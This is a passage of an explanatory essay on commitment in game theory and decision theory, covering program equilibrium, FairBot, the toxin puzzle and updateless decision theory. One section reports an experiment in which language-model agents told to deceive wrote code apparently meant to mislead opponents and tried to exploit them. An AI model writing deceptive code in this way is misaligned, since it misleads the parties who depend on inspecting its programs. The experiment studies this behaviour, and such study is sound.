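Ben gives in because he can adapt and the machine can't. Gilboa and Samet prove that the unrestricted player has a dominant strategy, which does at least as well as any other against every machine he might face. Roughly, he experiments until he knows how the machine behaves, then plays the best reply to it from then on. Ann can count on him to do this, so she picks the machine whose best reply suits her, which in effect gives her the advantage that Schelling found in moving first. Ben would be better off if she believed he wouldn't adapt.

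For this result to hold, the game must go on forever and the players must care only about their long-run average payoff, so Ben loses nothing by experimenting. The machine must also be connected, meaning that some sequence of Ben's moves leads from any of its states to any other. As Fortnow and Whang explain in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, this rules out "vengeful" machines, which might punish him forever for an early move. If Ben might be facing one of those, any experiment could be ruinous, and no single strategy is best against every machine. Fortnow and Whang therefore allow a grace period, comparing Ben's strategy only with others that would have made the same opening moves. They show that a computer program can then eventually do best against every finite automaton.

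A commitment may not influence an impatient player if its terms are hard to discover. Fortnow and Whang describe machines that defect until the other player happens to play a secret sequence of moves. A machine with 21 states can require a sequence of 20 moves, which Ben might need about a million rounds to find. If he cares even slightly more about this year than next, he may reasonably never look for it. A blackmailer should therefore make her demands easy to discover or show him the machine.

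None of this helps when one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, Ben can learn Ann's machine and then win every round. Gilboa and Samet show that in any zero-sum game, the unrestricted player can push the automaton's long-run payoff down to what it can guarantee itself. But Neyman's survey reports a theorem of Ben-Porath's that when both players are machines, the larger one gains almost nothing in the long run unless its size grows exponentially with that of the smaller one.

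If Ann outgrows her machine and can revise her play whenever she likes, the blackmail is still possible, since two unlimited players in an endless game can reach an equilibrium with the same payoffs. But they can also reach one where both always cooperate, or one where Ben does the blackmailing, so Ann can no longer rely on him to be the one who adapts. To get her old position back, she would have to choose to commit to what she once had no choice but to do, for example by publicly handing her moves over to the old machine.

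A person might adopt a simple rule for the same reason. Heller and Winter (2013), in *Rule Rationality*, study the strategic advantages of following rules of thumb that treat several games alike, when an opponent may observe that someone follows them. Someone who saw only the rule might attribute it to limited reasoning, but it would still be useful to a person who could analyse each game separately.

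### Programs that read each other

A player with no past or future dealings to rely on could still be trusted if the other player could look inside her. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) makes this precise. Each player submits a computer program, which serves both as instructions that a computer runs to produce the player's move and as a file that the other program can read.

For a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, so the player who deviated gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing her program, and Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. It produces cooperation in a game where players with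 unlimited reasoning ability but no such programs both defect.

The method also works in games other than the prisoner's dilemma. Players can write programs that punish anyone who submits a different file, and can thereby sustain any combination of strategies that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold her down to. Some of these combinations are lopsided. In the prisoner's dilemma, one program can always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, which gives the first player 1.2 and the second 2.4. The first player accepts this because deviating would bring her at most 1. Being able to read each other's programs therefore doesn't settle which agreement the players reach, and they may still want to commit early to a favourable one.

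This program takes hardly any intelligence, since it only compares two files. The players need each program to be open to inspection and impossible to replace afterwards. Tennenholtz builds both conditions into the rules of the game. If Ann could submit the cooperative program, let Ben's program read it, and then make the move herself, she would defect and get 3. So reading code can replace the effort of convincing the other side, but something still has to make the program's move binding.

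Comparing files is also very fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy would make the other defect against it. Two programmers who had the same idea independently would almost certainly write different files and get 1 each.

### Cooperation by proof and by simulation

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that do this using mathematical proof. The best known, FairBot, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

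Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, each waiting for the other to go first. But a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that they cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) goes through the derivation, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Let P be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate with each other.
2. If there is a proof of P, both programs will find it and cooperate, so P will be true. This follows from how FairBot works, so the proof system can itself prove "if P is provable, then P".
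3. Löb's theorem says that whenever such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can also prove P.
4. So there is a proof of P. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The argument never uses the exact text of either program, so comments and variable names no longer matter. FairBot is also hard to exploit because, as long as the proof system doesn't prove falsehoods, it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it. A program that defects against it therefore gets at most 1.

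As stated, FairBot searches every possible proof, which no real program can finish doing. Critch's paper extends Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length, so programs with limited resources can cooperate in the same way if they can search far enough. If the shortest usable proof has a million steps, two programs that can check two million steps will both cooperate, but they will both defect if they stop after half a million. More computing power leads to cooperation here, whereas in Neyman's model it undermines it.

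Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, uses simulation instead. His program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two of these programs meet, each may simulate the other, which may simulate the first in turn. But each simulated program also has a chance ε of cooperating unconditionally, so the chain eventually ends, and every earlier program in it copies that cooperation.

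A program that always defects against Oesterheld's program gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts that average from 1.2 to 1.02, but it lengthens the average chain of simulations from about 10 levels to about 100. An agent with more computing power can run the longer chain, so it can use the smaller ε and give a defector less to gain.

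Players who choose different methods might fail to recognise each other as cooperators. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) addresses this problem. FairBot and Oesterheld's program, at least, can cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, Oesterheld's program is certain to do so too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. FairBot, in turn, cooperates if there is a proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates. So if it is provable that Oesterheld's program cooperates, then it does. By Löb's theorem, it follows that its cooperation is provable, and so both programs cooperate.

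### Language models as programmers

Until recently, people wrote all the programs in this literature. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had large language models read and write them.

They first tested whether the models could understand strategic code. They took 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked 12 models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They removed the comments and disguised the programs' names so that the models couldn't rely on revealing names such as "tit for tat". The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time, and 84.2% of the time when they also replaced all the remaining names in the code with meaningless strings. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict. Some models did far better when told to reason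 step by step, and one small model improved from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code.

A simple calculation suggests that this accuracy, though imperfect, could support a commitment as long as nobody has designed a program to be misread. Suppose Ben's program cooperates when it predicts that Ann's will and otherwise defects, and its predictions are right with probability *a*. Ann averages 2*a* if her program cooperates and 3(1 − *a*) + *a* = 3 − 2*a* if it defects, so cooperating is better for her if *a* is above 75%. At 88%, she gets 1.76 by cooperating and 1.24 by defecting.

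In a second experiment, pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, the agents submitted new programs, which played ten rounds and could read each other's code as they played. Before the next stage, each agent could study its opponent's previous program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their own payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game about collecting coins on a grid.

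Every type of agent generally did best against cooperative agents. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but didn't do much better than those opponents. The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the coin game, the purely self-interested type took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population was stable, and so was an all-deceptive one.

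Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that the agents reach approximate program equilibria. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the simulation compares three sets of instructions, while a program equilibrium must hold against every program a player could submit. The agents may also have relied little on reading code. Their programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler, and most became variants of tit-for-tat that respond to the opponent's past moves. So the cooperation may have come more from repeated interaction than from commitment through code. A single match with no later stages would test Tennenholtz's idea better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study in which transparent reinforcement-learning agents failed to settle on cooperation.

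### Inspecting code and predicting an agent

The prediction test was easier than the problem two real players would face. It involved predicting what a program does against an opponent that always cooperates, but Ben needs to know what Ann's program will do against *his*, which may depend on what her program concludes about him. The programs in the library also weren't written to fool a reader, whereas in the matches, agents instructed to deceive sometimes wrote code that seemed mainly intended to mislead.

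Having an opponent's complete code doesn't always make prediction possible, even in principle. Fortnow and Whang prove that in the endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs from 0 to 4, there is an opponent that runs reasonably fast and has a best reply, but every computer program falls short of that reply's payoff by about 1. This is true even of a program whose author had the opponent's full code. Such opponents are contrived, and few people would want to build one if they hoped to be trusted. But the proof shows that reading an agent's code and working out how to deal with the agent are separate abilities.

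The difference matters in practice for agents built on language models. The code that runs such a model can be short, but the model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read the way they can read tit-for-tat. Proving that the model will cooperate seems infeasible for now. Another agent could simulate the model without understanding it, but would need a working copy and the same inputs, and would have to run an agent perhaps as large as itself many times.

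In the experiment, the agents avoided this problem by submitting short programs to play for them. A very capable agent that wants others to believe it might do the same, choosing a program simple enough for a weaker opponent to check. This would give it a limit like the one Neyman's machines had from the start. Its opponent could verify what the program would do, but would also need assurance that the agent couldn't replace the program before it moved.

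## Perfect reasoners who need protection from their own later choices

In all these games, commitment helps because another player responds to it. But someone may also want to bind herself when nobody else is involved, because she expects to make a choice later that she would object to now, like the woman who can't save for her retirement. She counts against the compensation view only if she would still have this problem when she could calculate perfectly.

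### Preferences that change as the day approaches

The economist Robert Strotz analysed this conflict in 1955 and showed that someone free to revise her plan may abandon it just because the date has changed, even if nothing unexpected happens. Economists often represent such preferences with two numbers, β and δ. The person counts today's costs and benefits in full, and multiplies those *t* days away by β × δ^*t*. The number δ represents ordinary impatience, which builds up steadily with each day of delay. The number β reduces everything after today by the same proportion.

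Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 1. On Tuesday she can do a task that costs her 6 units of effort that day and pays her 8 on Wednesday. On Monday, both the effort and the payment are in the future, so the task is worth

0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 8 = +1.

On Tuesday, she counts the effort in full but still halves the payment, so the task is worth

−6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2.

On Monday she wants to do the task on Tuesday, but on Tuesday she no longer wants to, even though she hasn't learned anything new or miscalculated. Ordinary impatience wouldn't cause this reversal. If β were 1 and δ were 0.9, she would value doing the task on Tuesday at 1.08 on Monday and 1.2 on Tuesday, so she would want to do it both times she considered it. If δ were 0.7, the values would be −0.28 and −0.4, so she wouldn't want to do it either time.

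Predicting this helps her only up to a point. Suppose she has to book a room on Monday for the task, which costs her 0.5 that day. If she wrongly expects to do the task, she books the room, skips the task and ends up with −0.5. If she predicts her behaviour correctly, she doesn't book and ends up with 0. But if she can also sign an agreement to forfeit 3 on Tuesday for skipping the task, she will book the room and do the task, since on Tuesday doing it is worth −2 to her and skipping it −3. On Monday this is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to her. Foresight therefore gains her 0.5, and the agreement gains her another 0.5 that she couldn't have got by reasoning alone.

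Being able to do the task on any day wouldn't help either. Each day, she would think that doing it tomorrow was better than never doing it, but that doing it today was worse. Someone who trusted herself to do it tomorrow would put it off every day. A perfect forecaster would know that she would refuse tomorrow too, so she would never plan to do it.

By Monday's valuation, then, binding herself is useful even when thinking takes no time or effort. A defender of the compensation view could reply that her preferences are defective and that a more capable agent wouldn't have them. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, reports that economists often think it permissible to care more about the near future, as long as this doesn't make preferences inconsistent over time. Philosophers who discuss the matter mostly regard it as a rational defect even when it is consistent. The woman's preferences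 fail both standards. Greene argues for complete neutrality about time, including between past and future. A neutral person would value the task at 8 − 6 = 2 on every day of the week, and she wouldn't need an agreement to make her do it.

However, someone can have defective preferences without lacking computing power. The defect and the lack might be connected, since Greene discusses an explanation on which the bias comes from a heuristic, or mental shortcut. An agent with unlimited reasoning wouldn't need the shortcut. But if she already had the preferences it produces, thinking faster wouldn't change them, and she would still want to put the task off.

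Philosophers also disagree about whether these preferences are irrational. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) argues that rationality applies to a person only at a particular moment, and depends only on her mental state at that moment. On this view, her decisions on Monday and Tuesday can each be rational even if together they leave her worse off, so that loss doesn't show that her bias is irrational. If Hedden is right, even a perfectly rational agent could have such preferences and gain from binding herself.

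Someone's values can also change for reasons unrelated to impatience. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, mentions an agent who cares only about the happiness of sentient beings but expects to care only about money later on. If she could, she would put her savings into a charitable trust today, where her later self couldn't reach them. Better reasoning would help her draw up the trust, but she would still need it. A more capable agent might be able to stop her values from changing, but that would also be a way of binding herself.

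All of these examples depend on judging the agreement by the earlier values. The agreement leaves the woman 2 worse off, by Tuesday's valuation, than if she had never signed it. It is easier to say that binding helps someone who wants the same things throughout.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) describes someone who needs protection from her own later choices. An eccentric billionaire offers her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether she intends to drink it, and if so, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and she can change her mind once she has it.

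Suppose she values the money at 100 and the illness at −1. She would drink the toxin to get the money, since that would leave her with 99. But by the afternoon she will already have the money or have missed it, and either way drinking will only make her ill. She knows at midnight that she will see it this way. If she expects to change her mind, she doesn't intend to drink, so she gets nothing.

Kavka rules out the obvious ways for the woman to make herself intend to drink the toxin. The contract forbids outside incentives, so she can't hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink, or agree to give everything she owns to her least favourite political party. It also forbids hypnosis and arranging to forget the facts. Kavka concludes that people only partly control their intentions, because their reasons for acting limit what they can intend, much as their evidence limits what they can believe.

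Better reasoning can leave her worse off. If she mistakenly believed that she had to drink the toxin to get the money, she could easily form the intention and would end up with 99. If she corrected the mistake before midnight, she would end up with nothing. A binding device, if the contract allowed one, would be worth nothing to her before the correction and 99 after it, whereas the compensation view predicts that better reasoning makes such devices less valuable.

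Gauthier and McClennen think that a rational agent could win the money without a device. McClennen defends "resolute choice", which means committing to the plan that was best in advance and carrying it out. He describes his project, in a passage Greene quotes, as a defence of "rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability".

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) starts with an agent who *can* use a device. She could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth that releases the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of her intention, using the device would surely be rational, even though she would have a miserable night as well as a day's illness. But she could get the same money without the miserable night by simply making up her mind to drink. Gauthier concludes that it must be rational to do that instead, and then to drink.

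An objector can agree that it is rational to *become* someone who would drink, but still insist that drinking is irrational. Gauthier answers that we should judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect on someone's life, including the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it recommends. A way of deliberating that leads her to drink also lets her form the intention to drink, and forming the intention and then drinking leaves her 99 better off. He counts an act as rational if the best way of deliberating would select it.

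He doesn't think she should carry out every plan she makes. When the time comes to act, she should compare how her life will go if she keeps her commitment with how it would have gone if she had made none. Drinking the toxin passes this test, since it leaves her with 99 instead of 0. Keeping a careless promise to meet someone fails it if she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If she has offered $100 for something that is worth $100 to her, she should pay even though the owner would have sold it for $50, because she is no worse off than if she had made no offer.

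This test still leaves room for binding devices. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that, when the time comes, she will learn that this vial would cost her 150 instead of 1. In advance, drinking whatever happens is worth

100 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 150 = 84.1.

But if she gets the bad news, drinking will leave her with −50, worse than if she had never made the commitment, so by Gauthier's test she shouldn't drink. She can foresee this at midnight, so she can't intend to drink whatever happens. If the billionaire pays only for an unconditional intention, she gets nothing, and a device would be worth 84.1 to her.

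Gauthier discusses a similar problem with an example about helping a neighbour. He suggests that a rational agent can make a risky commitment as part of a general policy, and keep it as long as the policy as a whole leaves her better off. This could work for someone who often receives such offers, but not for someone who receives only one. He also accepts that a rational agent can't sincerely make what he calls an "apocalyptic threat", because carrying it out would harm her more than the whole policy could benefit her.

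Bratman rejects the conclusion that she should drink. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), he criticises two theories, resolution and sophistication. A sophisticated agent adopts only plans that she expects to want to carry out at every stage. As Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman thinks resolution leaves people unable to change their choices when their ranking of the options changes. He thinks sophistication can't explain why people should sometimes stick to a plan when they currently rank another option higher.

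He proposes instead that she should stick to her plan if she would later regret giving it up and be glad to have kept it. The woman with the Tuesday task passes this test, because on Wednesday she will have gained 8 for 6 worth of effort. (She must count the effort when she looks back. If she ignored it, she would be glad even to have put in 20 worth of effort to gain 8.) The woman with the toxin fails it. If she drinks, she will look back on a day's illness that gained her nothing, because she already had the money.

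So Bratman can defend willpower against temptation without recommending drinking the toxin. This seems right if reasons for an act must come from what the act will bring about. But Gauthier thinks that some reasons for acting come from the reasons for having formed the intention. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both Gauthier's answer and McClennen's, and focuses on how rationally forming an intention relates to rationally carrying it out.

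Hinchman (2017) notes that forming an intention seems to make it rational to follow through even if you would change your mind on reconsidering, yet it isn't clear why your view when you act shouldn't decide the matter. His solution is that when you intend something, you expect a kind of story about yourself to move you to follow through when you act. That may be a good description of people. The solution would be less useful for an agent who reconsiders everything instantly, unless the story could still move her after she had seen the case for stopping.

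Philosophers also dispute whether she can form the intention at all. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* discusses the view that people can form an intention through deliberation only by considering reasons for the act itself. Several philosophers object that people can form intentions because having them is useful, and that this is sometimes rational. For example, someone who can't sleep because she is torn between two holidays may pick one just so she can sleep. But she also has some reason to go on the holiday she picks, whereas the woman with the toxin has no reason to drink it.

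A perfect reasoner can't win the money by thinking alone, whether Gauthier or Bratman is right. She also needs a committed policy if Gauthier is right, or an outside device if Bratman is.

The puzzle is less contrived than it might seem, because the machine that reads intentions doesn't have to be very accurate. Wapner (2024) gives estimates of 70–80% accuracy for current lie detection, both with people who are telling the truth and with people who are lying. At 75%, a woman who sincerely intends to drink and then does so averages 0.75 × 100 − 1 = 74, while one who only pretends averages 25. The sincere woman has the higher average as long as the accuracy is above 50.5%.

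A more serious limitation is that people rarely pay for an intention without caring whether anyone carries it out. Nuclear deterrence may be the nearest real case, and Kavka had made similar points about it in an earlier article. A government's intention to retaliate may prevent an attack, even though the government would have no reason to retaliate once the attack had happened. But deterrence works through other people's responses, and in a way so does the toxin puzzle, because the billionaire, though not a rival, pays according to the intention he detects in her. Greene argues that agents in puzzles of this kind run into trouble because others can reliably predict them. The toxin puzzle is therefore good evidence that perfect reasoners can benefit from commitment, but it doesn't show that they would benefit if nobody responded to them.

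### Satan's apple

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a case where the agent's values stay the same and nobody tries to read her mind. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She can take any finite number, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, and staying there matters far more to her than the apple.

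Meacham puts numbers on this. The first piece is half the apple and is worth ½ to Eve, the second is worth ¼, the third ⅛, and so on. Satan makes each offer in half the time of the one before, so that he gets through all of them in two minutes. Being expelled costs Eve 10. She believes that taking one piece won't affect which others she takes, and she reasons about each piece as follows:

1. Suppose she takes only finitely many of the other pieces. Then she stays in the Garden whether or not she takes this one, and taking it gives her more apple.
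2. Suppose she takes infinitely many of the others. Then she has to leave whether or not she takes this one, and taking it still gives her more apple.
3. So she does better to take this piece, whatever she does about the others.
4. The same is true of every piece, so she takes them all.

She ends up with the whole apple, worth 1, and loses 10 by being expelled, for a total of −9. Refusing every piece would have given her 0, and taking only the first ten would have given her about 0.999. She can foresee this loss before the first offer but has no reason to refuse any particular piece.

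If she had to choose all her pieces at once, she could easily avoid this by picking a large number, such as a million. No choice would be best, since she could always add one more piece to any finite number. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that the argument for taking each piece doesn't show that she should take them all. That inference is sound when there are finitely many options, because one of them must then be at least as good as all the rest, but it can fail when there are infinitely many.

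If Eve can irrevocably bind herself at the start to take a million pieces and then stop, she is in much the same position as if she were choosing all at once. Planning to stop doesn't help, because after the millionth piece she can reconsider, and taking one more will again look better. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that even a tiny chance that the binding would fail would be disastrous. If she had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would take infinitely many of them with probability 1.

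In another of their puzzles, a man in St Petersburg tosses a coin until it lands tails and offers Bill Gates an endless series of bets. The first pays $3 if the first tails comes on toss 1. The second loses $4 in that case but pays $9 if the first tails comes on toss 2. The third loses $10 if it comes on toss 2 and pays $21 if it comes on toss 3, and so on. Each bet is favourable by itself. The second, for example, has an expected value of ¼ × 9 − ½ × 4 = $0.25. But if Bill accepts them all, he loses whatever he wins on one bet, plus a dollar, on the next, so he is certain to end up $1 poorer.

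Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that the ability to bind oneself can save a perfectly rational agent from a sure loss. They think that agents who lack it may suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Binding was already well known to help people like Odysseus, who expect their values to become distorted. But Eve's values stay the same, and she chooses rationally every time by the ordinary standards of decision theory.

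In a version with many people, each piece has its own adviser, who decides whether Eve takes it. The advisers sit in separate cubicles and care only about her interests. Each should advise her to take the piece, for the same reasons as before, but their combined advice gets her expelled.

Their problem is worse than Whiff and Poof's. Whiff and Poof could have agreed to push their buttons, and then neither would have had a reason to back out. If Eve's advisers agreed to accept only the first million pieces, the next adviser could improve on the agreement by accepting his piece too, and so could every adviser after him. Regan's assurance that the best result is stable when everyone ranks outcomes identically doesn't help, because no result here is best. Like Sidgwick's enlightened utilitarian, an adviser might take his own refusal as evidence that similar advisers will refuse too, but Arntzenius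 and colleagues reject this reasoning because his choice doesn't cause theirs.

### Should we blame the decision rule?

Meacham objects to defending standard decision theory with what he calls the Binding Principle, which he attributes to Arntzenius and colleagues. It says that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if the theory gives that result only for agents who can't bind themselves. He argues that anyone who accepts this principle must also accept some unwelcome consequences in other debates.

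One of these concerns Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take both of two boxes or only the first. The second box always contains $1,000. The first contains a million dollars if a nearly perfect predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theorists judge a choice by what it will bring about, so they recommend taking both boxes, since the contents are already fixed. Evidential decision theorists also treat the choice as evidence about what the predictor did, so they recommend taking only the first. People who follow the evidential theory usually leave with a million, which its supporters count in its favour.

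Arntzenius later replied with a case where followers of the evidential theory do worse than followers of the causal theory. Suppose the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. A follower of the evidential theory then always backs the Red Sox, because that bet pays more if she is going to win and loses less if she is going to lose. On average she loses nine bets and wins one, so she ends up $7 behind. A follower of the causal theory ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees and on average ends up $7 ahead.

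But the follower of the evidential theory would do just as well if she could bind herself to back the Yankees before hearing any predictions, so by the Binding Principle her losses don't count against her theory. The principle doesn't protect the causal theory if the predictor filled the boxes before the player was born, because she can't bind herself in time to affect them and still gets only $1,000. Arntzenius and colleagues are themselves causal decision theorists, so their principle rules out a reply their own side could have used.

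Meacham's more basic complaint is that the principle changes the subject. An Eve who can bind herself has extra options, so she is facing a different decision. It would be useful to know everything too, but we don't excuse a theory for giving bad advice to people who don't. He would accept the excuse if every theory led Eve to disaster. But some don't. One alternative tells her to do whatever she would have bound herself to do at the outset, and this allows her to stop after a finite number of pieces. (It is close to the idea of choosing a policy before learning anything.)

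Meacham admits that under the alternative rule, an alcoholic should go to a bar for the atmosphere even if she believes that she would probably give in and drink there, because the best plan is to go and not drink. Someone who chose by predicting her own behaviour would stay at home. The rule that protects Eve could therefore be dangerous for people with weak self-control.

This dispute makes little difference to the compensation view. Both sides agree that an Eve who follows standard decision theory and can't bind herself ends up with −9, and that calculating faster wouldn't change that. If Meacham is right, a fully rational Eve would follow a different rule, but she would then have to refuse a piece that looked worth taking at the time. She would be relying on a committed policy instead of a binding device.

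Eve's case also affects the argument about procrastination. Philosophers often try to show that certain preferences are irrational by describing a "money pump", a series of trades that would exploit anyone with those preferences. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) points out that someone like Eve can be exploited in this way even though her preferences have no obvious defect. It concludes that if binding and similar solutions fail, money pump arguments are invalid. In that case, the losses of the woman who keeps putting off her task don't prove that she is irrational, though she may be irrational for some other reason.

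However, nobody ever has to make infinitely many choices, and Eve's problem disappears when there is a definite limit. If she had to leave the Garden for taking more than a million pieces, or any other finite number, she would take that many and refuse the next, because she would know exactly what she would lose by taking it. Binding herself would then gain her nothing, whereas it gains her nearly 10 when she is expelled only for taking infinitely many. Tenenbaum's baker, who could always listen to the radio for one more millisecond, is the closest to a realistic version. She has only finitely many milliseconds, but no particular one ruins the cake, so she might still do well to set a timer.

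## Updateless decision theory: keeping a commitment without a binding device

Under Meacham's alternative rule, Eve acts as she would have bound herself to act. Dai (2009) had already proposed a similar but more general theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, on the online forum LessWrong. The theory later became known as "updateless decision theory".

A standard agent updates her beliefs when she learns something, then chooses the best act given her new beliefs. An updateless agent makes every decision by choosing a policy, which specifies what to do after each thing she might observe. She judges policies by the beliefs she had before observing anything, and follows the best one whatever she then observes.

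McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a compact formula. The expected utility of a policy *f* is

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

where the sum runs over every way the world might go. For each such history *E*, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability that it happens if the agent's policy is *f*, and *U*(*E*) is how much she values it. She finds the policy *f*\* with the highest total. When she later observes *X*, she does *f*\*(*X*), the act that this policy assigns to *X*.

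An updateless agent can still learn from what she sees. Dai describes an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and the more probability she gives to the correct colour, the higher she scores. Her best policy is to state the proportion of red balls left, so she says 5/10 for the first ball and, if that one is red, 4/9 for the second. An agent who updated would say the same. The two methods give different answers only when what happens to the agent depends on what she would do in some other situation.

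Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, developed a related theory. Their agent asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, where a causal decision theorist asks which physical act would. In symbols, she picks the act *a* that maximises

E(*V* | do(*F* = *a*)).

Here *V* is the value of the outcome and *F* is the output of her decision procedure, given her beliefs and what she has observed. The "do" means that she imagines *F* changing to *a*, along with everything that depends on *F*, while the rest stays the same. An accurate prediction of her choice depends on *F*, even if the predictor made it yesterday. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer while both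 work properly.

Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who reasons exactly as she does. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects because her choice can't affect her twin's. Her twin does the same, so they get $1,000 each. A functional decision theorist reasons that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does, so she cooperates and they get $1,000,000 each.

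An evidential decision theorist would cooperate as well, but evidential and functional decision theory give different advice in another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. The evidential decision theorist pays, because paying would be evidence that the house has no termites. The functional decision theorist refuses, because refusing is the cheaper policy. If the chance of termites is 10%, a policy of paying costs 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $100,900 on average, while a policy of refusing costs $100,000.

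In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020), Levinstein and Soares defend functional decision theory and call it a generalisation of Dai's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version that chooses whole policies, so the two theories can count as one for most purposes here.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a woman dying in the desert. He offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He can't make her pay once they arrive, but he can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares value her survival at $1,000,000.

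A standard agent has nothing to gain by paying once she is in the city. She can foresee this in the desert, so she can't honestly say that she will pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. She is in much the same position as Ben, who couldn't get a loan from Ann.

An updateless agent compares the two policies as they look from the desert. If the driver is equally accurate with honest and dishonest people, a policy of paying is worth

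−0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −$10,990.

A policy of not paying is worth

−0.99 × 1,000,000 = −$990,000.

So she pays when she reaches the city, and because she is someone who will pay, she nearly always gets there. Paying would still be the better policy if the driver's accuracy were only slightly above 50%. If he could only guess, a policy of paying would lose her the money.

### Counterfactual mugging

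Someone might pay the driver out of gratitude or because she thinks she owes him. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* credits Vladimir Nesov with introducing, in March 2009, a case where the agent has received nothing. An honest and very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. He explains all this and tells her that the coin landed tails.

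Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But now she knows that the coin landed tails, so paying can't bring her anything. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, followers of both causal and evidential decision theory refuse at this point, though they would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked them beforehand.

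An updateless agent pays. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes her as reasoning that her decision affects both the heads case and the tails case, which keep their original equal weight even after she learns that she is in the tails case. The predictor, like the hitchhiker's driver, can be far from perfect. If he is equally good at recognising payers and refusers, paying is the better policy as long as he is right more than 50.5% of the time.

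This sort of commitment is more demanding than Gauthier's. Paying on tails fails his test for keeping a commitment, because it leaves her $100 worse off than if she had never committed.

### What happens to commitment

Suppose the predictor had offered her a contract before the toss that would force her to pay on tails. A standard agent should pay up to $4,950 for it, because without it she gets nothing. An updateless agent shouldn't pay anything for it, because she will pay on tails anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares count it as an advantage of their theory that followers don't need binding precommitments, which take foresight and often money to arrange. Such precommitments also have to be in place before anyone makes the prediction. A follower of their theory can act as she would have committed herself to act, even if she first hears about the problem when it is her turn to choose.

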